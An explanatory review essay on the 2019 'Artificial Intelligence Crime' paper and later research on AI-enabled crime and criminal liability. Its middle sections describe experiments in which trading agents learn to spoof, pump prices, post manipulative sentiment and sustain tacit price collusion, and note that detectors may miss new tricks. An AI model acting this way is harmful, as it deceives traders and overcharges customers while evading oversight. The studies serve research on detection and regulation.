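# "Artificial Intelligence Crime": King, Aggarwal, Taddeo and Floridi on the foreseeable criminal uses of AI

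## What the paper asks and how its map of AI crime was made

AI-Crime, or AIC, is a name for criminal acts in which artificial intelligence plays an essential part. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and reviewed research on the subject in law, computer science, psychology and robotics. The four authors, Thomas King, Nikita Aggarwal, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, an Oxford University department that studies the social side of digital technology. Aggarwal also belonged to the university's law faculty. Taddeo and Floridi, both philosophers, also belonged to the Alan Turing Institute in London.

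King and colleagues searched the literature in October 2017. In 2018 they circulated the paper as a preprint and, in April, submitted it to *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The journal published the final version online on 14 February 2019 and printed it in the first issue of its 2020 volume, so some later writers date it 2019 and others 2020. King and colleagues did not rerun the search before publication, so the preprint and the published article contain the same results.

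King, Aggarwal, Taddeo and Floridi asked which threats from AI crime are both plausible and fundamentally new, and which technical or legal solutions exist or could exist. As evidence that the subject was real, they offered two experiments run by researchers, with no actual criminals involved. In one, software wrote personalised phishing messages on Twitter. In the other, a trading program learned to place deceptive orders in a simulated market.

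### What counts as AI, and what counts as crime

King, Aggarwal, Taddeo and Floridi take their definition of AI from the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name. The proposal described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. Floridi reads this as a counterfactual: if a person did the same thing, we would call it intelligent. The definition therefore concerns only outcomes and actions, and leaves open whether the machine thinks. This suits a paper about crime, because the authors can treat AI as a "reservoir of smart agency on tap", open to good and bad uses, without first settling what a machine mind would be. They use "artificial agent" to mean a software or robotic system that acts with some independence from the people who made or deployed it.

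King and his co-authors define a crime as any act or omission that English criminal law punishes. They chose English law only to make the analysis concrete, and they hold that their conclusions also apply to other legal systems. Criminal liability first requires an *actus reus*, a criminal act or omission that is voluntary. Most serious offences also require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Software might carry out the act without any person having the guilty mind, which is why liability is one of the paper's main problems.

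AI must also be "essential" to the crime, which the authors distinguish from "necessary" in a footnote. They write that transport is essential for getting from Paris to Rome, although one could walk. In the same sense, AI is essential to a crime if the crime would probably not have happened without it. AI need not be sufficient, since people and ordinary equipment may do the rest.

This test is harder to apply than the example suggests. Fraudsters sent tailored phishing messages long before software could write them, but each one took so much work that hardly anyone could have written fifty thousand. Whether AI is essential therefore depends on whether the crime is a single message or a whole campaign. The paper includes automated phishing, so in practice it counts AI as essential when AI greatly reduces the work an old crime takes.

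### The search, step by step

The authors began with a broad search of five databases, combining words for AI with words for crime. Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science cover most academic fields, PhilPapers covers philosophy, and SSRN holds working papers, many of them in law and economics. Most results were about using AI to prevent crime or enforce the law, and very few were about AI causing crime or helping people commit it.

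So they searched one class of offence at a time, taking their crime areas from the chapters of *Archbold*, the standard practitioner's book on English criminal law. For each area, they combined its name and some synonyms with a string of AI terms. For offences against the person, for example, they used "homicide", "murder", "manslaughter", "harassment", "stalking" and "torture". The AI terms were "Artificial Intelligence", "Machine Learning", "AI Ethics" and any word beginning with "robot" or ending in "bot". They also required the word "Ethics".

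The search probably missed a good deal of relevant work because its terms included "ethics". An engineer who shows that machine learning can break into a bank's computers has no particular reason to use that word, though philosophers and lawyers use it all the time.

Five areas produced results. The authors took only the first 50 Google Scholar hits for each area, 250 in all. Scopus yielded 26 papers and Web of Science 14, and 21 of those 40 came from the search on drugs. SSRN and PhilPapers yielded none. Nine more areas returned nothing significant from any database: money laundering, conspiracy, motoring offences, weapons offences, criminal damage, and crimes against the state, the course of justice, public morals and public order.

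These zeros are weak evidence that nothing had been written on those subjects. The broad search had found 26 papers on SSRN and 27 on PhilPapers. The search for commercial crime found nothing on SSRN, but when King and colleagues discuss price-fixing software, they rely on a working paper by Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke that is on SSRN. The search may have missed papers on money laundering in the same way.

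King and his co-authors then applied three filters. An act had to be plausible, meaning that it had already happened or was likely with existing technology; unique, meaning that AI was an essential factor; and a crime in domestic law, which ruled out war crimes and other international offences. They assigned each passage in the remaining articles to a crime area and noted any threat or solution in it. Finally, they searched by hand for more papers that supported or contradicted their findings. Some of this material is newer than the original search, such as their source on synthetic video, a February 2018 essay by Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Another researcher could repeat the search but not the selection, because the paper does not give the number of articles that passed the filters or the number added by hand.

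### Five areas and four threats

Four problems kept turning up in more than one crime area, and the authors call them cross-cutting threats. Emergence is behaviour of an artificial agent, or of several together, that goes beyond what its designers expected. Liability is the concern that existing rules for assigning criminal responsibility will not fit acts that artificial agents carry out. Monitoring covers the trouble of detecting such acts, tracing them to a person and following them from one system to another. Psychology is the effect of AI on someone's state of mind, either because it wins a victim's trust or because it makes an offence seem normal to a potential offender. King and colleagues set these against the five areas in a table:

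| Crime area | Emergence | Liability | Monitoring | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and commercial crime | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Drug offences | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Offences against the person | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Sexual offences | | | | ✓ |
| Theft, fraud, forgery and impersonation | | | ✓ | |

The map is based on scholarly literature, not crime figures. A tick means that at least one author had raised the concern, whether or not the police had ever encountered a case.

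The tick for sexual offences is the weakest of the nine. It depends on the idea that humanlike robots or chatbots might normalise sexual violence, which the authors call speculation. They also found no evidence that anyone was selling robots that simulate rape. They had said they would disregard speculation without scientific support, although their plausibility filter left room for uncertain areas.

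Some of the blanks are harder to explain. Theft and fraud has no tick for psychology, yet the authors describe bots that befriend people on social networks, gain their trust and collect their personal data, which is the first kind of psychological threat in their definition. Offences against the person has no tick for psychology either, although the definition explicitly mentions crimes against the person. The same row is blank for monitoring. Yet Floridi (2019), in *Asking "Whodunnit?" in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers published eleven days after the paper, warned that bots spreading hate about an individual would be difficult to trace.

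King and his co-authors anticipated some of this. They write in a footnote to the table that a concern missing from the literature, and from their analysis, may still belong in the study of AI crime. That is a fair defence of a cell nobody had written about, but it does not cover fraud and psychology, where the concern appeared in both the literature and their own text.

The table's largest gap is computer misuse, which in English law includes breaking into other people's systems and damaging their data. It is neither among the five areas with results nor among the nine without. The paper mentions machine-generated malware under monitoring and returns to cybersecurity in its conclusions. But anyone who used the table to decide where police should look first would overlook hacking, which is about the most obvious crime to commit with a computer.

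The paper ends with five directions for research, and several of them are admissions about the map:

- **Areas.** Only one paper had dealt with AI in interrogation, and the work on market manipulation by artificial agents consisted entirely of simulations. Theft in online games needed study too. The authors found social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access, plausible but short of real-world evidence. Homicide and terrorism were notably absent from the literature.
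- **Dual use.** Lawful tools also serve criminals, as unmanned submarines do. The authors want to know whether restricting the release of AI tools works, given that outsiders may simply rebuild them.
- **Security.** Here they disagree with Miles Brundage and colleagues, whose 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* counted AI among the best hopes for defence against automated hacking. King and colleagues think that relying on it too heavily can backfire, and they ask for research on alternatives, including people and social factors.
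- **Persons.** Almost nothing was known about who becomes an AI criminal. They propose long-term studies of victims, offenders and developers from different backgrounds.
- **Organisation.** AI might serve tightly run drug cartels or loose markets on the dark web where criminals sell one another services. The authors' particular fear is that it will "deskill" crime, so that people without expertise can take it up.

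### Later maps

The paper was read well beyond Oxford. Zahra Vahabi, a doctoral student in criminal law, translated it into Persian for a law journal's special issue on AI. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, credits King and colleagues with introducing the term AI crime and calls the paper seminal. Meanwhile, other researchers were mapping AI crime by quite different methods.

One ranking of AI crimes came out of a two-day workshop in February 2019, the month the paper appeared online. University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime helped to organise it, and 31 people from universities, government, the police, defence and business attended. They worked in small groups and ranked possible crimes on four scales: harm, criminal profit, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to defeat. They could include acts that were not yet illegal. Of 18 categories,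 audio and video impersonation ranked as the most worrying and forged art and music as the least. The top group also included tailored phishing, AI-written fake news, large-scale blackmail, attacks on AI-controlled systems and driverless vehicles used as weapons.

King and colleagues did not rank anything. They give synthetic video one paragraph, under harassment, and synthetic voices a short passage, under fraud. The workshop's ranking is more useful to someone dividing a budget, but it is the judgement of 31 people, most of them based in Britain, and the organisers called the results speculative.

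Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, which has the same main title as the earlier paper, again drew on the literature but added reports and representative incidents. They separate malicious use of AI from malicious abuse of it. Malicious use covers social engineering, misinformation, hacking and autonomous weapons. The abuse category is based on the weaknesses of AI models and covers integrity attacks, membership inference attacks, unintended outcomes and algorithmic trading. Integrity attacks make a system give wrong results, and membership inference attacks reveal whether particular data was used to train a model. This classification therefore gives hacking its own category and includes AI systems as targets.

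Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, written for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, starts with hacking and malware. Maras sorts offences into crimes against the machine, using the machine, in the machine (illegal content such as AI-generated images of child abuse) and by the machine. Eight years after King and colleagues ran their search, Maras says nobody knows how common these crimes are. Countries share no definitions or categories for AI crime and no standard way of recording it, so the available information comes from criminal cases, government press releases and the news.

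Campedelli has a different objection, which is that most of this literature treats AI as a tool of a human being who plans the crime and profits from it. Campedelli argues that criminologists should also study AI agents as actors that may themselves produce criminal outcomes, because such agents increasingly deal with one another without a person in between. *The New Actor*, an article in the journal *Criminology, Criminal Justice, Law & Society*, makes a related proposal to add AI as a fourth actor alongside the perpetrator, the victim and the justice system.

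A system has agency in Campedelli's sense if it interacts, acts autonomously and adapts, so it doesn't need a guilty mind. These criteria come from a 2004 paper by Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which also supplied the account of artificial agents in "Artificial Intelligence Crime". King and colleagues' map already had a column for emergence, but Campedelli also divides multi-agent systems by the source of the wrongdoing. In a maliciously aligned system, people build in the criminal aim. One agent might look for gullible people on social media while a second befriends them, a third extracts their passwords and a fourth moves the money. In unplanned emergent deviance, the agents are individually harmless and the offence arises from their interaction, as when a network of legitimate financial assistants learns to deceive clients.

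Campedelli also asks whether machines will go on imitating people, whether theories of human crime will explain what machines do, which crimes will change first and how policing would have to adapt. Campedelli is fairly definite that fraud and cyberattacks will change first, because they don't require a body, and that burglary and assault will change much later, if robots ever make them practical.

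There is still little evidence of AI agents acting as offenders. Campedelli lists seven examples of unlawful or harmful behaviour in multi-agent systems, but five are experiments or demonstrations. The other two are price collusion among algorithms, in the German petrol market and online retail, and the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Both involved much simpler software than the agents Campedelli has in mind.

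## Crimes that nobody planned: market manipulation and price fixing by software

Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. A trader who owns shares might enter large orders to buy more, just below the current price. Other traders see the apparent demand and bid the price up, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the orders. Honest traders routinely take each of these steps too, so the offence lies in the sequence and the purpose behind it.

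A trading program could learn to place false orders and then cancel them without anyone asking it to. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total. If the reward is profit, and cancelled orders happen to raise profit, training will favour cancelled orders. The reward doesn't account for honesty unless someone designs it to. King and colleagues say that this had already happened in a simulation, where an agent placed false orders while exploring, the profits reinforced the behaviour, and the agent kept using it to make money.

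### The study behind the claim

Their evidence is *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), which did something rather different. It models a trader in a rising market who wants to hold as many as possible of two futures contracts. The market is a board of six squares, two high and three wide. Moving up means buying one contract, and moving right means buying the other. The goal is the top right corner. The top centre square is blocked to represent a contract that hardly anyone is trading.

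The trader can make four honest moves, make the same four moves in a "manipulative" form, or do nothing. A manipulative move shifts the blockage from the top row to the bottom one. The rules therefore include the effect of spoofing from the start, and the board has no order book in which a program could learn by chance to place false orders. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this board because manipulation might not be optimal on a more complex one, which would have removed the core of their analysis.

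They then worked out the best move from each square with the standard value equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here V(s) is the value of being in square s, R is the immediate reward for action a, and P is the probability that the action leads to square s′. The discount factor γ, which they set at 0.95, makes later rewards count for slightly less. Their method, value iteration, starts from a guess at the values and applies the equation repeatedly until they settle. It needs R and P in full from the start, so the program doesn't have to explore, but it also can't discover anything that R and P leave out.

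On this map, a spoofer starting in the top left corner reaches the goal in two moves, while an honest trader needs four: down, right, right and up. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then increased the penalty for manipulation. Once it rose from 1 to 4.53 per manipulative move, only honest moves were optimal anywhere on the map.

That figure can be reconstructed by assuming that the goal keeps giving a reward of 1 at every later step, which makes arrival worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The honest route from the corner is then worth about 12.58. One spoofing move followed by an honest one is worth 17.10 minus the fine, so spoofing loses its advantage when the fine reaches about 4.52. This threshold depends on how much longer the honest route is on a six-square board. The fine also applies to every manipulative move, whereas a real regulator has to catch the trader first.

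The study's profit figures come from a separate simulation, which used closing values of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ Composite share indexes over 92-day periods. Spoofing made 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and buying and holding 5.83%. Spoofing beat honest trading by less than one percentage point, and the standard deviation for each was about six points. Historical prices cannot react to a new order either, so the benefit of spoofing must again have come from the modellers' assumptions.

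The study shows that a profit-maximiser will manipulate the market if manipulation is one of its available actions and costs little enough. King and colleagues cite it as evidence that spoofing emerges through exploration, but it does not show that.

### Programs that had to find the trick

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, ran an experiment much closer to the one King and colleagues describe. Byrd simulated a stock exchange with about a thousand other traders, ten of whom predicted short-term price moves from the order book, the public list of unfilled orders. The experimental trader could buy immediately, place a buy order slightly below the market price, refresh or cancel its open orders, sell, or wait. No action was labeled "manipulative". The reward was profit, minus a small charge for each request to the exchange.

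After ten simulated days of training, the program had learned to spoof. The version Byrd used for the final comparisons earned an average of $61,764 a day, mainly at the expense of the ten traders who read the order book. A restricted version that could only buy immediately, sell or wait earned $405 a day and never spoofed.

Byrd then tried to train the habit away. A neural network learned to recognise spoofing from sequences of twenty orders and cancellations, using examples from a spoofing program that Byrd had written by hand. It gave each sequence a score, Θ, between 0 and 1. One method shrank the reward for a profitable sale according to that score:

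$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

Under the first method, a trade that looked exactly like spoofing earned nothing. The second method made the program less likely to choose actions that would make its recent history look like spoofing. The average score fell from 0.755 to 0.072 with the first method and 0.043 with the second, and the traders made about a third as much profit as the spoofer.

This is encouraging, but the reformed traders still earned around fifty times as much as the restricted one, and the same ten order-book readers still bore the losses. Byrd attributes the extra profit to the wider choice of actions. But the programs may have found another way of misleading people that was new to the detector. Byrd concedes that this kind of guidance can only inhibit behaviour it recognises.

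This study also involved a good deal of human design. Byrd had filled the market with traders who could be fooled and had checked beforehand that spoofing would be profitable. But the program assembled the sequence itself from innocent parts, which did not happen in the earlier study.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, make the same criticism of the 2016 conference version of *Learning Unfair Trading*, the one that King and colleagues cite: the model assumes the manipulation, and the agent does not learn it. Their own learner sees only the time, the current price and how many shares it holds. In their market, a trade of volume v moves the price permanently by

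$$f(v) = \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}, \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

With so small an exponent, an order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with a series of small purchases and then sell everything at once. The learner learned to do this, buying for twenty steps and selling everything at the twenty-first. This resembles a pump-and-dump scheme, in which someone inflates the price of a share and then sells to latecomers, but here the purchases alone raise the price.

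The result depends heavily on volatility, the random movement of the price. At an intermediate level, the learner made a small but statistically significant profit after only 500 practice rounds. A rival method that was given the correct form of the market, but had to estimate the parameters from 500 sample trades, lost money. At low volatility the learner also made a profit, though the rival method did better once it had 5,000 samples. At high volatility no method worked, even one with full information about the market. The high level was the realistic one, because Tsaknaki and colleagues had derived it from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The intermediate level was less than a fifth as high.

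Two features of the set-up made the discovery easier. The program had to start and finish with no shares, and prices had no trend, so it could make money on average only by manipulating the price. The reward formula also included a term that directly rewarded buying. When the researchers reversed the sign of that term, the program sold first and bought back at the end. Some of the "pump" may therefore come from how they wrote the reward rather than from anything the program learned about the market.

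### Adding a voice

Real pump-and-dump schemes usually depend on spreading claims about a stock. King and colleagues describe a network of social bots, programs that pass for people on social media, which spread false information about a barely traded company. Its shares rose from less than ten cents to more than twenty dollars in a few weeks. People planned that fraud, but King and colleagues also cite a forecast by Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan that trading agents able to read and post on social media might learn such schemes on their own.

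Byrd (2025) built an agent of this kind in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*. At each turn it chose two numbers, one for how many shares to trade and one for how positive or negative to sound. A small language model turned the second number into a post about the stock. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone. The learning agent was instructed only to maximise its reward and had no information about what the two numbers meant.

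In the same market, the agent's average daily profit across nine securities was roughly $530 without its posts and $800 with them. The trader who read the posts lost 14% more. The agent's language model generated one post accusing other people of a pump-and-dump.

These results are weaker than they look. Profits fell for two of the nine securities, and results for a single security typically varied by one or two thousand dollars from trial to trial. Byrd also measured them on the same hour of trading that the agent had trained on. The victim followed a fixed rule and could not learn to discount what it read. Still, the experiment shows that an agent needs very little understanding to sway a reader, because it can do so by adjusting a setting while a separate system writes the text.

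In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two language models lawful trading tasks in a simulated market. None of the models' orders triggered a spoofing alert, and the only alerts came from trades a model made with itself.

### Price fixing without an agreement

Sellers who agree to keep prices high commit an offence in many countries. As King and colleagues report, the competition lawyers Ezrachi and Stucke argue that pricing software can keep prices high without any such agreement.

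Suppose two sellers each pay 6 for an item and charge 10. Customers buy 100 items and split evenly between them, so each seller earns 50 × 4 = 200. If one seller cuts its price to 9 and the other does not react, the first sells all 100 items and earns 100 × 3 = 300. But if the other matches the cut at once, each sells 50 items and earns only 50 × 3 = 150.

| | Items sold | Profit per item | Total profit |
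|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 10 | 50 each | 4 | 200 each |
| One charges 9, the other stays at 10 | 100 for the cheaper seller | 3 | 300 for the cheaper seller |
| Both charge 9 | 50 each | 3 | 150 each |

A human rival might take a week to notice the cut, and the extra 100 earned in that week could make the cut worthwhile. Software that watches prices continuously notices the cut immediately. If both sellers know that the other will match at once, neither has any reason to cut, and the price stays at 10. This result is hard to handle in law because matching a rival's price is normally a sign of healthy competition. Whether the result can be an offence when nobody intended it is a question of liability.

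The argument assumes that a seller who cuts its price will meet a response. Tran and Yu (2026) test this assumption in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which language models kept prices above the competitive level or coordinated in auctions. Most of these experiments measured only the outcome. In one, the researchers inferred punishment partly from a correlation between each seller's price and its rival's previous price, but Tran and Yu found the same correlation in a model they had told to consider only current profit.

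Their own, more direct test is to copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compare the other seller's next move with its move in the original. If both were charging 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63, a rival that drops to 1.63 has matched the cut in full. Even without a cartel, a seller considering only its current profit would match between 29% and 44% of a cut. A response counts as punishment if it is larger than that and leaves the price-cutter worse off.

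The test gave different results for sellers with nearly identical prices. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that always copied its last price, and the model learned to keep its price high. When they paired it with a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Both had learned to avoid price cuts because the training rival matched them. But neither reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, and the cut would have been profitable.

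They trained the same model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and this time it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of that version also charged twice their cost and earned almost the same profit, but here, when one copy cut its price by 10%, the other responded fully and the cut lost money. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Only this pair fits Ezrachi and Stucke's account, and only four of nine training runs produced it.

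Models that had received instructions but no training in the game rarely punished anyone. Among those that Tran and Yu tested, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. It also wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other models wrote about them too, but never acted on them. When the researchers expressed the same market in a currency unit ten times smaller, six of seven results shifted, which suggests that many of the high prices came from models reacting to the numerals they were shown.

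An overcharge is the same for customers whatever causes it, but the remedy depends on the cause. A single competitor could profit by undercutting sellers who only expect punishment, but it would lose money against sellers who actually punish. The experiments therefore support Ezrachi and Stucke's mechanism as a possibility, but also give good reason not to assume it whenever software charges too much.

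Tran and Yu also found that no language model learned unaided to start an all-out price war, although this would have stopped the undercutting rival and earned more than matching its price. The models didn't learn it because they hardly ever tried it. Each of nine training runs produced between 5 and 23 such responses out of about 40,000. Simpler learning programs that tried every price did find it, but they had thirty times as much experience. A learner picks up the profitable offences it happens to attempt, so what it learns depends heavily on which actions its designers make available and how widely it experiments.

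### Three ways to prevent it, and what is wrong with them

The bluntest remedy in "Artificial Intelligence Crime" is to limit what an agent may do or where it may do it. The paper's example is Germany, which set aside areas for testing self-driving cars that stayed below a certain level of autonomy. In a market, such a limit can prevent spoofing, as it did for Byrd's restricted trader, which could not cancel an order after placing it. But honest traders cancel orders constantly as prices change, so a firm would be reluctant to give up cancellation just because a program might misuse it.

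A more flexible idea is a legal compliance layer, software that checks an agent's plans against written rules while the agent runs and removes the unlawful ones. When several agents might break the law together, the layer can change one agent's plan to prevent this. Some designs come with a mathematical proof that the agent will follow the rules, to the extent that the proof's assumptions match the real world.

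King and colleagues see a constitutional problem with this. A person can break an ordinary law and then argue in court that it did not apply, but an agent with a compliance layer never reaches that stage because an interpretation of the law is already built into its software. They quote the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who objects that code lacks "the possibility of contesting its application in a court of law".

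The objection is strongest where the law is vague, as it is on spoofing. American law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel, which no one can determine from a single order. A programmer must therefore replace the legal test with something measurable, such as the score from Byrd's detector. The agent would then block orders that a neural network classified as spoofing, and a trader whose lawful order was blocked would have trouble even identifying which rule was wrong.

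Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a system of this kind for finance and use spoofing as their worked example. A module beside each trading model would monitor for suspicious sequences of orders and intervene within milliseconds. A firm-level module would combine orders from all the firm's models, since several agents could spoof together even if each agent's orders looked legitimate. Regulators would run their own modules across many firms, and independent auditors would check the results.

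Kurshan and colleagues propose that the system log each intervention and the version of the policy in force at the time. This partly answers Hildebrandt's point, because a firm could find out why the software had blocked an order, though it would still need somewhere to appeal. The proposal is only a design, and nobody has shown that the layers would work together.

A compliance layer can't work if the owner leaves it out. King and colleagues therefore discuss a further safeguard, proposed by Dave Cliff and Linda Northrop, in which regulators would run each new trading algorithm in a simulated market and certify it before its owner could use it in a real one. Private companies might pay for the simulator as a common good.

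Markets are hard to predict by simulation because they are chaotic, and small differences in the starting conditions can lead to quite different results. King and colleagues cite Bruce Edmonds and Carlos Gershenson, who regard such simulations as poor at specific predictions but useful for revealing that some unforeseen event is possible. A regulator could learn that an algorithm is capable of spoofing, but not how often it would spoof or how much damage it would do.

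A regulator would learn even less from a test that found no misconduct. Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner made a reliable profit from manipulation at two levels of volatility and none at a third, so a regulator who had tested only the third might have passed it. The result can also depend on which other algorithms are in the test. Tran and Yu's price-matching model acted only defensively against the rival it trained with, but began to enforce high prices when paired with a copy of itself. Competing firms may well buy the same model, so a certifying authority would have to test each algorithm against its own copies as well as against unfamiliar algorithms.

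## Who is liable when an artificial agent carries out the act

Suppose the owner of a small trading firm installs a learning program and tells it to maximise profit, and the program learns to spoof by placing false orders. A court could not find that the program had a guilty mind, because it has no mind. The owner could have one, but did not place the orders and may not have known about them.

King and colleagues separate two versions of this problem. Some offences have an intention threshold, meaning that someone must have wanted the act to happen. If the owner wanted the program to spoof, the owner has the intention but the program carries out the act. McAllister (2017), in *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, describes this as a splintering of the crime between a human and a robot. Other offences have a knowledge threshold, meaning it is enough that someone knew the program would or could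 commit the act. If the program is complicated, its owner and programmers may fail to predict what it does, and then nobody has a guilty mind.

In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2017, the Oxford lawyer Rebecca Williams pointed out that if ignorance protects owners, they gain by not finding out what their systems do, because the less they know, "the more they will be able to deny liability". The committee reported the following April that liability law might need reform, according to the New Law Journal's *How to sue a robot?* (2018).

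English law treats people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it. This only partly settles who is liable, because an owner who sees only a daily profit figure may never suspect anything, and a firm can arrange its reports so that nobody does.

### When there may be no crime

King and colleagues say market manipulation requires an intention to deceive. If a program learns to spoof and nobody intended it to, nobody has committed market manipulation. Their main example of emergent crime therefore falls outside their own definition of AI crime.

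Price fixing raises the same difficulty. The UK's cartel offence, in section 188 of the Enterprise Act 2002, applies to an individual who agrees with one or more other people to fix prices or make certain other arrangements between businesses. Two sellers whose programs separately learn to keep prices high have not agreed to anything. They might commit the offence by agreeing to use the same program for that purpose, but that would be an ordinary agreement between people.

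Britain's civil rules on market abuse cover orders that give a misleading impression of supply or demand, even if nobody meant to mislead, so a regulator could fine the trading firm without proving a guilty mind. In finance, the gap in liability therefore mainly affects criminal punishment.

### Four models and one trading program

King and colleagues set out four models of liability and cite the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy for all of them, but only three are his. He proposed perpetration via another, natural probable consequence and direct liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), and later restated them in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*. The fourth, command responsibility, comes from international criminal law via McAllister.

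Perpetration by another covers people who use someone or something else as an instrument. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, gives the example of a man who orders his dog to attack somebody. The dog is an "innocent agent" because it cannot form a guilty mind, so the owner is the perpetrator. Likewise, a trader who sets up a program to spoof is guilty of spoofing. The model does not apply if the person using the instrument did not intend the result.

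King and colleagues would support this model with a proposal from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Machines would refuse criminal orders by default. Only the person deploying them could override the refusal, and doing so would be evidence of intention. This would not help with the trading program, whose owner only told it to make money, because there would be no refusal to override.

Command responsibility makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, the commander must have known or "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps against them. King and colleagues call this a knowledge standard, but it also applies to commanders who were merely careless. The statute covers only international crimes, so a court could apply the doctrine to a trading firm only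 by analogy.

King and colleagues also say that this model normally makes it clear how to divide liability among commanders, interrogators and designers. They quote a sentence from McAllister about Darth Vader's interrogation droid in *Star Wars*, a machine plainly built for torture, and McAllister says only that liability there may seem "a bit clearer". McAllister finds liability harder to divide for a machine with lawful uses, and doubts that the doctrine will hold up.

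Under natural-probable-consequence liability, people are liable for crimes they should have foreseen. Kingston explains that American prosecutors normally use it against accomplices who knowingly helped with one criminal scheme, to hold them liable for a further crime that followed from it. Hallevy extends it to programmers and users who had no criminal plan but were reckless or negligent. King and colleagues suggest applying it to emergent market manipulation. But if the offence requires an intention to deceive, proof of negligence cannot establish that intention.

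The table applies these three models to the owner of the trading program, assuming that spoofing requires intention.

| The owner's state of mind | Perpetration by another | Command responsibility, by analogy | Natural probable consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended the spoofing | Liable | Liable | Not needed |
| Knew and let it continue | Liable if the court infers intention | Liable | Not liable without intention |
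| Should have foreseen it | Not liable | Liable | Liable only if the law creates a negligence offence |
| Could not have foreseen it | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Under direct liability, the program itself would be the offender in all four cases, provided the law treated it as a person and attributed an intention to it.

In practice, knowledge can quickly become evidence of intention. Suppose the owner reads a log on Monday showing that the program makes money each time it places and cancels large orders. If the owner leaves it running on Tuesday, a jury could easily infer that the owner intended Tuesday's spoofing. Reading the log therefore carries a legal risk, as Williams points out.

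The range of things an owner should foresee also grows over time. Before Byrd's experiments, an owner could plausibly say that nobody expected a profit-seeking program to discover spoofing by itself, but that is harder to say now.

### Blaming the machine

Direct liability is the only model that produces an offender when no person could have foreseen the act. Its supporters can draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps to predict its behaviour. McAllister cites Dennett's example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Dennett wrote that its designers did not beat Kasparov, because none of them found the winning moves. Likewise, the owner of the trading program did not find the profitable sequence of false orders. But Dennett thought that moral responsibility required a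 "higher-order" kind of intentionality, so this argument does not show that the program is blameworthy.

King and colleagues side with John Searle, who denied that computers understand anything. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the man answers written questions correctly without understanding them. On this view, a trading program processes orders without understanding what it means to deceive someone.

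The law's treatment of companies offers only limited support for attributing a guilty mind to an artificial agent without settling this dispute. Companies have no minds, but the guilty mind the law attributes to them belongs to a human being. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that British courts have traditionally looked for a senior person who represents the company's "controlling mind and will". When the owner and programmers of a trading program are all blameless, a court has no such mind to attribute to the program.

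Agents are also hard to punish. Krook argues that if a court bans one copy of an agent, the user can start another. Banning the underlying model would also remove copies that did nothing wrong. Krook discusses a proposal to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" with its own money, which a court could at least fine. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised legal personality for AI systems as a possibility in a 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, but did not recommend it.

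King and colleagues worry that convicting machines would excuse the people behind them. One of Hallevy's own examples, which Kingston repeats, supports their worry somewhat. In this account, a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory identified a worker as a threat to its mission, calculated that the most efficient solution was to push him into a machine, and did so. But the accident happened in 1981, when factory robots could not identify threats or compare ways to remove them. Describing the accident as a planned killing draws attention away from whoever was responsible for safety at the factory.

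### Agents that hire people

Krook tests the models on AI agents that pay people to do physical work. An agent with a payment card can already hire someone through an online labour platform. On RentAHuman, a site built for this purpose, an agent offered a job delivering a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club.

Krook imagines an agent that divides a terrorist attack into small jobs. One person buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, a third rents storage space, and others find a sporting event and buy tickets. Each job is lawful, and none of the workers knows about the other jobs, so a court would treat them as innocent agents and look for the person using them, as in the old case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The wife was innocent, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

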